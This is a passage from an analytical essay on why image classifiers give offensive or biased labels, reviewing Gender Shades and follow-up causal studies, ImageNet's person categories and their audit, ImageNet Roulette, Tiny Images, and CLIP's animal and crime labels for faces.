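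The group then tried other cartoon characters in Google's service. In most cases, a dark overlay on the skin was enough to change the label from a human to an animal. This is better evidence than the thermometer test, because it covers several pictures and the edit produced the offensive label instead of removing it. However, AlgorithmWatch gave no count, and the pictures were cartoons. Many cartoon characters are animals, many of them brown, so a classifier could learn that a brown cartoon figure is probably a bear or a monkey. That spurious signal would be harmful, but it might not carry over to photographs of people.

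A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch also reported that her iPhone had labelled her children "Animal". Apple did not answer, but Frey again called Google's result unacceptable and said several teams were investigating. She added that models can learn and amplify biases in their data, which is true in general but doesn't identify the cause here.

### Error rates of gender classifiers

Researchers have taken the method furthest with gender classifiers, which label a picture of a face "female" or "male". Neither label is a slur, though the wrong one can be humiliating. These classifiers were useful for research because their errors were common enough to count.

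*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services in April and May 2017 on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
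|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors. The right-hand column doesn't show this. Dark skin alone doesn't explain the pattern well, since Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of similar quality for everyone. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else, so poor photographs can't explain most of the gap.

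By the paper's figures, about 570 of the 589 darker people sat in African parliaments, so a comparison by skin type is very nearly a comparison of Africans with Europeans, who also differ in hairstyle, make-up, clothing and face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, and that it might go along with face shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rarer in the training data. Testing this required changing the skin while keeping the rest of the face the same.

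### Skin, hair and the shape of the face

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues did this with IBM's service. Most of them worked for IBM, which had a stake in the answer, but they could use the service only as an outside customer would, by submitting pictures and reading scores. They rebuilt the parliamentary collection with 1,204 portraits. By August 2018 the service's accuracy was 82.5% on darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% on every other group.

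They first separated each picture into brightness and colour. In these evenly lit portraits, light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. One of their methods added the same amount of brightness to every skin pixel. The other, called optimal transport, gave the skin the range of brightness of another person's skin while changing the picture as little as possible. The second method was slower but produced more natural-looking pictures.

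Most scores barely changed. The service's score runs from 0 (female) to 1 (male), and lightening the images by the simpler method changed it by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the darker women. Of the 212 darker women, the simpler method corrected the labels of 5 and optimal transport corrected the labels of 9. Darkening the images of the 296 lighter women caused no new errors with the simpler method and 2 with optimal transport.

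Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair for women in general, but the effect looks larger when compared with the number of errors. An accuracy of 82.5% means about 37 mistakes among 212 women, and the more realistic lightening corrected 9 of them, roughly a quarter. The team reported no control, such as a change to the background, so some of those 9 labels might have changed after any edit. Even if all 9 count, skin brightness leaves about three quarters of the errors unexplained.

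Hair was the next suspect, because most of the women whom the service took for men had short hair. Its accuracy was as follows:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter women | 90% | 99.5% |

Of the darker women, 72% had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. Combined with the accuracy for each hair length, these shares imply a rough accuracy of 80% for darker women and 95% for lighter women, which doesn't quite match the team's overall figures. Accuracy for darker women was 75% with short hair and 92% with longer hair, so if 46% of them had had short hair, their overall accuracy would have been about 84% (0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92%). The gap would have shrunk from 15 points to 11. The different shares of short hair therefore account for less than a third of the gap, although "short" is a crude category that includes both shaved heads and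 bobs.

The team could not change hairstyles convincingly, so it cropped the pictures to the face and trained new classifiers on the crops. The gap persisted, with one of these classifiers getting 66.3% of darker women right and 80.6% of lighter women. This shows that a classifier without access to hair can have the same kind of gap. Muthukumar and colleagues inferred that hair length does not cause the gap either, but that goes too far, because IBM's original service did have access to hair and may well have used it.

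That left the face itself as a possible cause. The team trained another classifier on celebrity photographs and searched for the smallest part of each image that alone produced the same answer. For women these parts were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. Since European and African women differ on average in the shape of their lips and cheekbones, a model trained mainly on Europeans might do worse on Africans. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not alter lips or cheekbones to see whether the label changed.

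In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found a way to vary hair as well. They used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a row of numbers into a realistic picture of an invented face. People rated 5,000 such faces for skin colour, hair length, gender and other attributes, and the team worked out which direction to move the numbers to change each attribute.

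These directions overlap. Moving towards shorter hair also made the faces look more masculine. The team therefore subtracted the overlap. If *h* is the direction for hair and *g* the direction for gender, the corrected hair direction is

*h* − ((*h* · *g*) ÷ (*g* · *g*)) *g*

where the dot stands for multiplying the two rows number by number and adding up the results. The corrected direction is at right angles to *g*, so a step along it should lengthen the hair without changing the apparent gender. The team produced 1,000 sets of eight faces, with every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Human raters then judged all of them again, because the generator sometimes missed its target. The whole project took 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200.

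The researchers tested two classifiers of their own. On real parliamentary portraits, both made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. This pattern disappeared on the synthetic faces. Changing skin colour had no consistent effect, but the classifiers mislabelled women with short hair more often than women with longer hair. In a statistical model that included all the attributes, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

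| | Skin colour | Hair | Face shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | More errors on darker faces, cause left open | Not measured | Possible cause |
| Muthukumar and colleagues | Minimal effect | Gap persists without hair | Likely cause, never altered |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Negligible effect | Short hair raises women's error rate | Not varied separately |

Both experiments found that skin colour was not the main cause, but their results for hair differed. The difference may come partly from the use of different classifiers and partly from the generator. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The beard would make him easier to classify, which may explain why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned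 woman, and nobody had rated the pictures for earrings. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would make fewer errors on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of dark skin.

Both experiments also changed the colour of a face while trying to keep its features the same, so they could not show whether the features common among African women cause errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that their classifiers need more training photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, not simply more of dark-skinned women. But photographs of dark-skinned women also show their hairstyles and face shapes, so adding them might reduce errors even if skin colour does not cause them. Neither team retrained a classifier to compare the two remedies.

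Later work supports the suspicion about hair, though mostly for face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, chose test photographs in which hairstyles covered the faces of men and women to a similar extent. The accuracy gap between the sexes largely disappeared. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as one of the main issues in both face recognition and gender classification.

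Skin colour may matter more in bad photographs than in official portraits. Cameras often expose light skin better than dark skin, and brightening a picture can't restore detail the camera never recorded. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports error rates on corrupted pictures of faces of 8.5% for lighter skin and 9.7% for darker skin. Among men aged roughly 18 to 45, there were 27 errors on darker faces for every 20 on lighter ones. The lighter and darker faces belonged to different people, so hair and face shape could again explain some of the difference, but the result is a reason not to apply the findings from parliamentary portraits to photographs of a dim concert.

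Google removed gender labels from its Cloud Vision service in February 2020, on the grounds that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*. Removing the labels stopped the errors without anyone having to find their cause, as blocking the gorilla label had.

### Whether equal numbers of photographs give equal accuracy

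The usual advice is to add photographs of the missing group until the training data are balanced. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested this advice by changing the training data instead of the picture. They trained face-recognition models on a collection that sorts people into four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), then tested them on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

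In one experiment each model saw only a single group. These are the average accuracies over five training runs of ArcFace, the best of the four methods they tried:

| Trained on | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

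The usual advice holds up well for African faces, on which a model trained on African faces did 14 points better than one trained on Caucasian faces. It fails for Asian faces, which models trained on African or Caucasian faces recognised better than a model trained on Asian faces did. This may be partly because the Asian training pictures are less useful, even if there are many of them. The face fills more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures, while the African and Caucasian training pictures match the test pictures more closely.

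The researchers also tried 89 mixtures of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. They measured unfairness as the variance of the four accuracies, which is the average squared distance from their mean. With equal shares, accuracy was 71.7% for both African and Asian faces, 75.3% for Indian faces and 80.7% for Caucasian faces, and the variance was 13.53. Raising the African share to 30% and lowering the others to about 23% each reduced the variance to 8.24, while mean accuracy stayed at 74.8%.

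This is the paper's main comparison, and it is weaker than it looks. African accuracy rose by 1.3 points and Caucasian accuracy fell by 1.4, so about half of the gain in equality came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. With 6,000 test pairs, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. Two other mixtures in the paper differ only in that 84 Caucasian people replace 84 Indian people, yet their variances are 9.33 and 12.16. Swapping 84 of 5,000 people should hardly matter, so some of the drop in variance from 13.53 to 8.24 is probably also luck.

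The finding that equal shares left a gap of 9 points between the best and worst groups still stands. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that balance can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal results. They also compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures of one group: five more of each of the 2,500 people already there, or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of the same people raised accuracy more than adding new people in all but one comparison. That might not hold for an image tagger, which has to learn how people in general differ from animals, not how one person differs from another.

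### Altering the question as well

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, so a tester can keep the picture fixed and change the question. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) changes both the picture and the question to sort a model's errors. The researchers asked four openly available models nearly 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, such as where an insect is native to. They had first dropped every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white image instead of the photograph.

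The sorting begins with a recognition check, in which the model has to confirm the right name ("Is the plant in the image a ...?") and reject three wrong names of the same kind. Random yes-or-no answers would pass one time in sixteen. If the model fails, the error counts as an unknown entity. If it passes but got the original question wrong, the researchers ask again with the name in the question, for instance "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?". A correct answer then means that the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggests that it lacks the fact.

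To study poor-quality pictures, the team took images that a model recognised and gradually added blur, noise and compression and lowered the resolution until recognition failed. These failures are artificial, so they can't show how often poor picture quality causes errors in ordinary use.

| Outcome, as a share of questions | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
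| Does not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Has the fact but fails to use it | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Seems to lack the fact | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The ranges cover the four models. So most wrong answers came after the model had recognised the subject, and better photographs would not have helped with those.

Vo and colleagues then trained small programs to predict the type of error from the model's internal activity, and applied a matching repair, such as a cleaned-up image or a rewritten question. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out the repairs. When the model lacked facts, GPT-5 supplied the relevant evidence, and this repair produced the largest share of the gain in most settings. Such help would improve many answers even if the programs had predicted the wrong type of error. A stricter test would apply every repair to every type of error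 and check whether the matching one helps most.

None of these questions concerned offensive labels, but the same procedure could be used on the thermometer picture. A tester could ask the model whether the object is a thermometer, a gun, a drill or a hairdryer, and repeat the questions with different skin colours and with the hand cropped out. If the model recognised the thermometer in every version but still described the one with darker skin as threatening, training it on more pictures of thermometers would probably not help. Vo and colleagues warn against treating their categories as the true causes of errors, since a model may pass the recognition check even if it has identified the object only roughly.

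## Insulting categories and stereotyped photographs in ImageNet

People who tested Google's and Apple's software could alter the pictures they sent in, but they never saw the pictures the companies had used for training. ImageNet's makers, by contrast, put their photographs and label list online. Researchers have relied heavily on the collection. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the paper that introduced it had more than 76,000 citations by November 2024. Investigators who went through the collection found the cause of some offensive labels and a likely cause of others.

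### Nouns from a dictionary, pictures from search engines

In 2009 researchers at Princeton and Stanford set out to find photographs for the English nouns in WordNet, the hierarchy that Bertinetto and colleagues later used to measure how bad a mistake is. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been compiling WordNet by hand since 1985. Each entry is a set of synonyms, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh", with a definition. An entry became a category in ImageNet if the team could find pictures for it. ImageNet grew to about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which are kinds of people.

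*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the pictures got their labels. A program sent each noun to several image search engines and downloaded the results. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was right, so more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, checked over 160 million candidates. Each worker saw the name and definition of one category with a batch of pictures and clicked on those that showed it. A picture was added to the collection once enough workers agreed.

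This procedure checks only whether the pictures match the words. A worker could decide that a photograph did not show a "loser", but could not object that nobody should get that label from a photograph. People also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a certain thing, as Yang and colleagues point out. With so many candidate photographs, workers were likely to accept a few even for a word that no photograph can show.

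In 2009 the ImageNet team dropped every entry whose WordNet definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". But WordNet's compilers had not marked all the insults, so many stayed in ImageNet.

The pictures could mislead even when the category's name was harmless. Most photographs in the category "Bahamian" show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, which were also the ones workers could agree on.

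For ten years few people paid attention to any of this. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual contest, and only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019 the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put a classifier called ImageNet Roulette online. It was trained only on ImageNet's person categories, excluding proper nouns. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector looked for faces and the classifier labelled each one. If the detector found none, the classifier labelled the whole scene. *Excavating AI*, their essay accompanying the project, cites examples from the training data, including a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob".

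Some of the labels were sensible. Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reports "politician" for John F. Kennedy and "newsreader" for the television journalist Diane Sawyer. But Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, got "wrongdoer, offender". The technology reporter Julia Carrie Wong got two slurs for East Asian people, according to Silicon Republic. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* reports that a white reporter and his white editor got labels unrelated to race, while many people of colour got only an ethnic label.

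The cause of the slurs is easy to establish. A classifier with a fixed label list can return only the words on it, so deleting a slur from the list guarantees that no photograph will get it. Google's block on "gorilla" also keeps the word from appearing, but that word is the right label for some pictures, and blocking it may hide a confusion that the model still has. A slur is never the right label, but this training data uses slurs as labels, so even a model that had learned it perfectly would insult people.

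Deleting words does not explain why Kima got "offender" and someone else got "newsreader". *How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes an artist whose label was a string of synonyms for "nerd". When he took off his glasses, it became "rape suspect", and when he rearranged his hair and smiled, it became "first offender". Such small changes can alter the top label only if several labels have nearly the same score. If the probability were spread evenly over 2,800 labels, each would have about 0.04%, so the top label may well have had only a few per cent. The tool apparently had no minimum score for showing a label, and every picture got one.

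To find out whether dark skin made the classifier more likely to label someone "offender", somebody would have to count who appears in the photographs under that label and then retrain the classifier with a different mix. Nobody seems to have done that count. Yang and colleagues counted skin colours only in the categories they had decided to keep.

Paglen has written, in *ImageNet Roulette*, that the project lets the training set "speak for itself". That is a little overstated, since the artists chose to train on the person categories alone. The essay admits that people typically use ImageNet to recognise objects, and a classifier trained on the contest's 1,000 categories can't label anyone an offender. Roulette therefore showed what the data could produce, but gave no evidence that any product was labelling its users this way. Crawford and Paglen had already answered this objection by saying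 that the offensive results were the point, because AI systems classify people all the time without showing them the labels.

Roulette made far more people aware of the problem, but it can't have prompted the ImageNet team's audit. Yang and colleagues began the audit in September 2018, disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019 and submitted their paper that August. There was some confusion about credit, as the team announced its clean-up on 17 September 2019, while Roulette was spreading on Twitter. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen applauded the team for acting "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was".

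Michael Lyons, who helped create a set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions that the essay attacks, criticized the essay and the related exhibitions in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020). The essay condemns ImageNet for using people's photographs without their knowledge, yet its own illustrations, "and many more", were shown in a gallery in Milan. The essay does hide the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures.

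### Which categories the audit removed

Yang and colleagues first had twelve graduate students read all 2,832 person categories and their definitions, and mark each as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive words were those that could hurt someone if misapplied, such as religions, nationalities and words like "thief". The researchers told the students to reject a category if they could think of any reason to, which is why "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" were removed along with the slurs.

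In the second round, the team tested whether a photograph could show each remaining category. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how easily each word brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team discarded ratings from workers who did badly on control words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "Utopian", and averaged the rest, about nine per category. Categories that averaged below 4 failed, including "hobbyist" (1.20) and "bookworm" (3.77), while "cashier" (4.20) and "rock star" (4.86) passed.

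| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

The two removals add up to 2,674 categories and just over a million images. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had updated the download and gave the number of removed categories as 2,702. However, the new version has exactly 2,674 fewer categories and 1,043,587 fewer images than the old one.

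The rating scale measures how easily people can picture what a word means, but a classifier needs something visible in the photograph. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is a daughter. Yang and colleagues suspect that the raters were thinking of their own daughters.

Low accuracy is not a reliable sign of such categories. The team tested this by training a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 training pictures each. It got 63.8% right on the categories that had passed the rating and 53.0% on those that had failed. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only 0.23, so the ratings account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, failed the rating, but the classifier was 89% accurate on it. Many of the category's pictures show old artefacts, which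 look nothing like the photographs of people in other categories. Ordinary testing would miss this problem, because the test pictures come from the same searches as the training pictures and contain the same artefacts.

The clean-up was far from complete. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found 25,593 images from removed categories still in the cleaned version under other labels. Pictures from "cover girl", for example, remained under "G-string". They also report that "rapper" contains only Black men. More worryingly, hardly anyone seems to use the cleaned version. Of 65 models in a popular online library that were trained on large versions of ImageNet, only one used the cleaned version, although 20 were newer than the clean-up.

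This partly answers the complaint that Roulette was artificial, since developers were training on the insulting categories. However, they usually adapt such a model to another task with a different label list, which removes the slurs. The survey doesn't test whether the features learned from those categories do any harm in the new task.

Luccioni and Crawford's deeper objection is that a photograph can't show who somebody is. A woman holding a child may not be the mother, and a person is a "stranger" only to somebody else. Crawford and Paglen had already argued that deleting offensive terms could not fix a project that sorts people by appearance. They are right about "debtor" or "snob", where even a flawless classifier would only repeat a guess. I find the argument less convincing for "skier", which describes what a person is visibly doing. The argument also doesn't help explain why a classifier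 gives one person an insulting label and another a complimentary one.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

If WordNet was the source of the insults, other collections built on it should contain them too. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane checked two such collections in *Large image datasets* (2020). They found racial slurs among the categories of 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University had introduced in 2006. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". In a collection from the Chinese company Tencent, Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that Yang and colleagues had rejected, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

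The makers of Tiny Images took it offline at the end of June 2020 and apologised. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated procedure that had relied on nouns from WordNet. This explanation is convincing, because the program had copied the words from there. But it only explains the insults in the data, and Prabhu and Birhane did not show that any classifier trained on Tiny Images had called a person by one of these names.

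At first the makers apparently meant to clean the collection. Futurism quotes them as saying they had taken it offline so that the offending images and categories "can be removed". Later they withdrew it permanently instead. They could easily have deleted the offensive words, but the collection also contained pornographic pictures, including some taken up women's skirts without consent. Such pictures could be anywhere among nearly 80 million, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The statement said that people could have difficulty recognising what was in them, so even checking every picture by hand would not guarantee that all the offensive ones were removed.

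### Black people and the label "basketball"

The contest's 1,000 categories include no slurs for people, but a classifier trained on them can still stereotype. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) examined the category "basketball" with ResNet-101, a widely used classifier at the time. To find which pictures the model treated as typical of basketball, they measured how hard it was to change the model's prediction for each picture.

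Their method reverses ordinary training. Gradient descent changes the parameters to lower the loss on a picture. Stock and Cisse left the parameters alone and changed the pixels to raise the loss:

new picture = old picture + 0.001 × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each number in the picture, so every step raises or lowers each number by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction makes the model less confident in the correct label. They took up to ten steps. Pictures that the model still labelled correctly after ten steps were "prototypes", the ones it classified most confidently. Pictures whose label changed after a single step were "criticisms", which the model had barely classified correctly.

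They then counted the people in both groups and compared them with the training pictures. The rows can add up to more than 100% because one picture can show several people.

| Basketball pictures | At least one white person | At least one Black person |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 55% | 53% |
| Prototypes | 44% | 78% |
| Criticisms | 90% | 20% |

Black and white people were about equally common in the training pictures, yet the model was most secure on pictures with Black people and least secure on pictures with white people. Stock and Cisse also tested pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The model labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the other picture in each pair a different label.

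The percentages probably come from a small number of pictures. Stock and Cisse describe a "reduced subset" and give no counts. The contest's validation set, which they used for their other experiments, has 50 pictures per category, and in an earlier experiment on 20 categories, only about a tenth of the correctly labelled pictures remained after ten steps. Their percentages are consistent with a Black person appearing in 7 of 9 prototypes and 2 of 10 criticisms, but also with larger groups. Even with groups that small, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

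A more serious worry is that the prototypes may differ in other ways. Photographs of professional games, with bright jerseys and a clear view of the ball, may be the easiest to recognise and may also show more Black players. The pairs from the internet were meant to address this, but Stock and Cisse do not say how many they tried or how they chose them. The meaning of the result also depends on whether the pictures contain a basketball. If both photographs in a pair do, the model got the white player wrong. It has stereotyped the Black person only if there is no basketball in the picture.

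Stock and Cisse call the reasons for the bias "unclear". They suggest that Black people, although no more common than white people in the basketball pictures (53% against 55%), are more common there than in other categories. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* found faces in 17% of the contest's images. The earlier audit found dark skin in an average of 6.2% of images in the full collection's person categories. If the same share applied to the contest's faces, about 1% of its images would show a dark-skinned face and about 16% a lighter one. The presence of a Black person would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by about 50 (53% ÷ 1%), and that of a white person by only about 3.5 (55% ÷ 16%).

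The real figures surely differ, since many people appear in photographs without a visible face, and skin colour is not the same thing as race. But the audit found a similar pattern, with dark skin in 34.5% of the "basketball player" pictures, more than five times the average. If this is the cause, the other 999 categories would need more Black people in them, rather than any change to the basketball pictures, which are already balanced.

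Stock and Cisse showed that this model associated Black people with basketball and offered a good guess about the reason, but they did not confirm it. A retraining test would settle whether the guess is right. One could replace some pictures of people in other categories with pictures of Black people, keeping the total number the same, then train several models on the old and new collections and count how often each labels a Black person without a ball "basketball". Stock and Cisse left such work to future studies.

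### Reading a list and counting photographs

Twelve students could review every person category in ImageNet because anyone who reads an insulting word can recognize it. But the same students, following their instructions, would have had no reason to object to "gorilla" in a list of animals, even though the label is offensive when a classifier applies it to a person.

Reading a list of categories doesn't reveal a skew in the photographs. Somebody has to suspect it, decide what to count and then look at the pictures. Yang and colleagues collected 109,545 judgments from workers on 13,900 images in 139 categories. They found dark skin in 66.4% of the pictures of rappers and 51.9% of those of first ladies, most of which were photographs of Michelle Obama. The judgments covered only gender, skin colour and age, so they could not have revealed a skew in clothing. Stock and Cisse found that their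 model very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball", and often labelled photographs of street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light". They wrote that they had concentrated on race because people spot racial biases easily.

Software can count faster, but its errors affect the result. Prabhu and Birhane ran a face detector over the contest's pictures and found people in 83,436 of them. Yang, Yau and colleagues, working with a slightly larger set of the pictures, found faces in 243,198, nearly three times as many. If a detector misses dark faces more often than light ones, a count based on it will understate how many Black people are in the data. For this reason, Yang and colleagues had human workers count skin colours. That is feasible for 13,900 pictures but not for collections scraped from the whole web, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025)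 uses automatic labels for gender and ethnicity.

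## Animal and crime labels for faces in OpenAI's CLIP

ImageNet's photographs are public, but OpenAI has never released the captioned images it used to train CLIP, its zero-shot classifier. Outsiders therefore can't search them for the cause of an insulting label, though some have studied similar models trained on public data. Outsiders can still run CLIP with labels they choose. OpenAI's own researchers did this first. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) included insults among the labels and counted how many faces received them.

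### Ten thousand faces and 21 labels

The pictures came from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced across seven racial groups. Fourteen of the labels were ordinary descriptions, one for each combination of racial group and sex. The team added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). For each of 10,000 faces, they recorded which label CLIP ranked highest.

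| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Overall, CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rate for Black faces (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%) was nearly twice that of the next group, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Nobody outside Google could make this kind of count for Google Photos.

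Unlike the animal labels, the crime labels went to White faces more often than to Black faces, 24.9% against 16.4%. Men got crime labels more often than women, 16.5% against 9.8%. With both kinds of label combined, Black and White faces got offensive labels about equally often, and Indian faces slightly more often.

Agarwal and colleagues don't explain the high rate for White faces. "Criminal" can get the highest score because it fits a face well or because the correct label fits badly, and the second may be happening here. Captions on the web seldom mention that somebody is white, so a label containing "White" may score low even on a White face, and "criminal" can then outscore it. Captions may mention more often that somebody is East Asian, which would help explain why hardly any East Asian faces got an insulting label. One could test this guess by replacing the fourteen descriptions with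 plain "man" and "woman" and checking whether the rate of crime labels falls most for White faces.

The absolute rates mean less than the differences between groups. A third of the available labels were insults, and every face was given a label because there was no minimum score. Picking labels at random would have produced 19% non-human labels and 14% crime labels. A photo app with thousands of labels and a minimum score would give far fewer people offensive labels, though perhaps still people from the same groups.

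### What one extra label changed

CLIP gave offensive labels most often to people under 20, assigning a non-human label to about 14% of them and a crime label to about 18%. Agarwal and colleagues then added one harmless label, "child", and reran the test. The table gives the share of faces that got either kind of offensive label.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
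| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" removed 88% of the offensive labels for children aged 3 to 9 and half of those for people aged 10 to 19, but adults' rates hardly changed. Adding a label doesn't change a picture's similarity to the other labels, so any face that lost its offensive label must have been labeled "child" instead, including about one in a hundred of the people over 70.

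Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP scores a photograph of an eight-year-old at 21.0 for "suspicious person", 20.8 for the highest-scoring of the fourteen descriptions, and much lower for everything else. Softmax turns this into 55% for "suspicious person" and 45% for the description. If the user then adds the label "child", which scores 23.0, the probability of "suspicious person" drops to 11%, although its score is still 21.0 and the model has not changed.

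When CLIP labeled a child "criminal", it had computed only that this text was closer to the picture than the twenty others, which doesn't mean it believed the child was a criminal. Part of the reason "criminal" scored higher than the alternatives is that they did not include "child". When the researchers added that label, most of the errors for young children went away, which confirmed that its absence had been a cause.

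A missing word is a poor explanation for a Black adult being labeled "gorilla", because the original list already had a correct label for that person. The paper breaks the results down by race and by age but not by both, so it is unclear how many of the Black faces with non-human labels belonged to children. The results for people over 70 are also hard to explain. Their rate of crime labels was about 0%, so nearly all of their offensive labels must have been non-human ones, at about twice the average rate for all ages.

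Agarwal and colleagues also tested CLIP on portraits of members of the United States Congress, using a list of 300 occupations as labels. At a threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both sexes were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A user who saw only the leading labels would have missed these associations.

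### A neuron for dark-skinned people and gorillas

The missing label explains why CLIP gave many children insulting labels, but not why it matched so many Black faces so strongly with "gorilla". To explain that, researchers have to look at the model's features. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines neurons near the end of the half of CLIP that processes images, mostly in a version called RN50x4.

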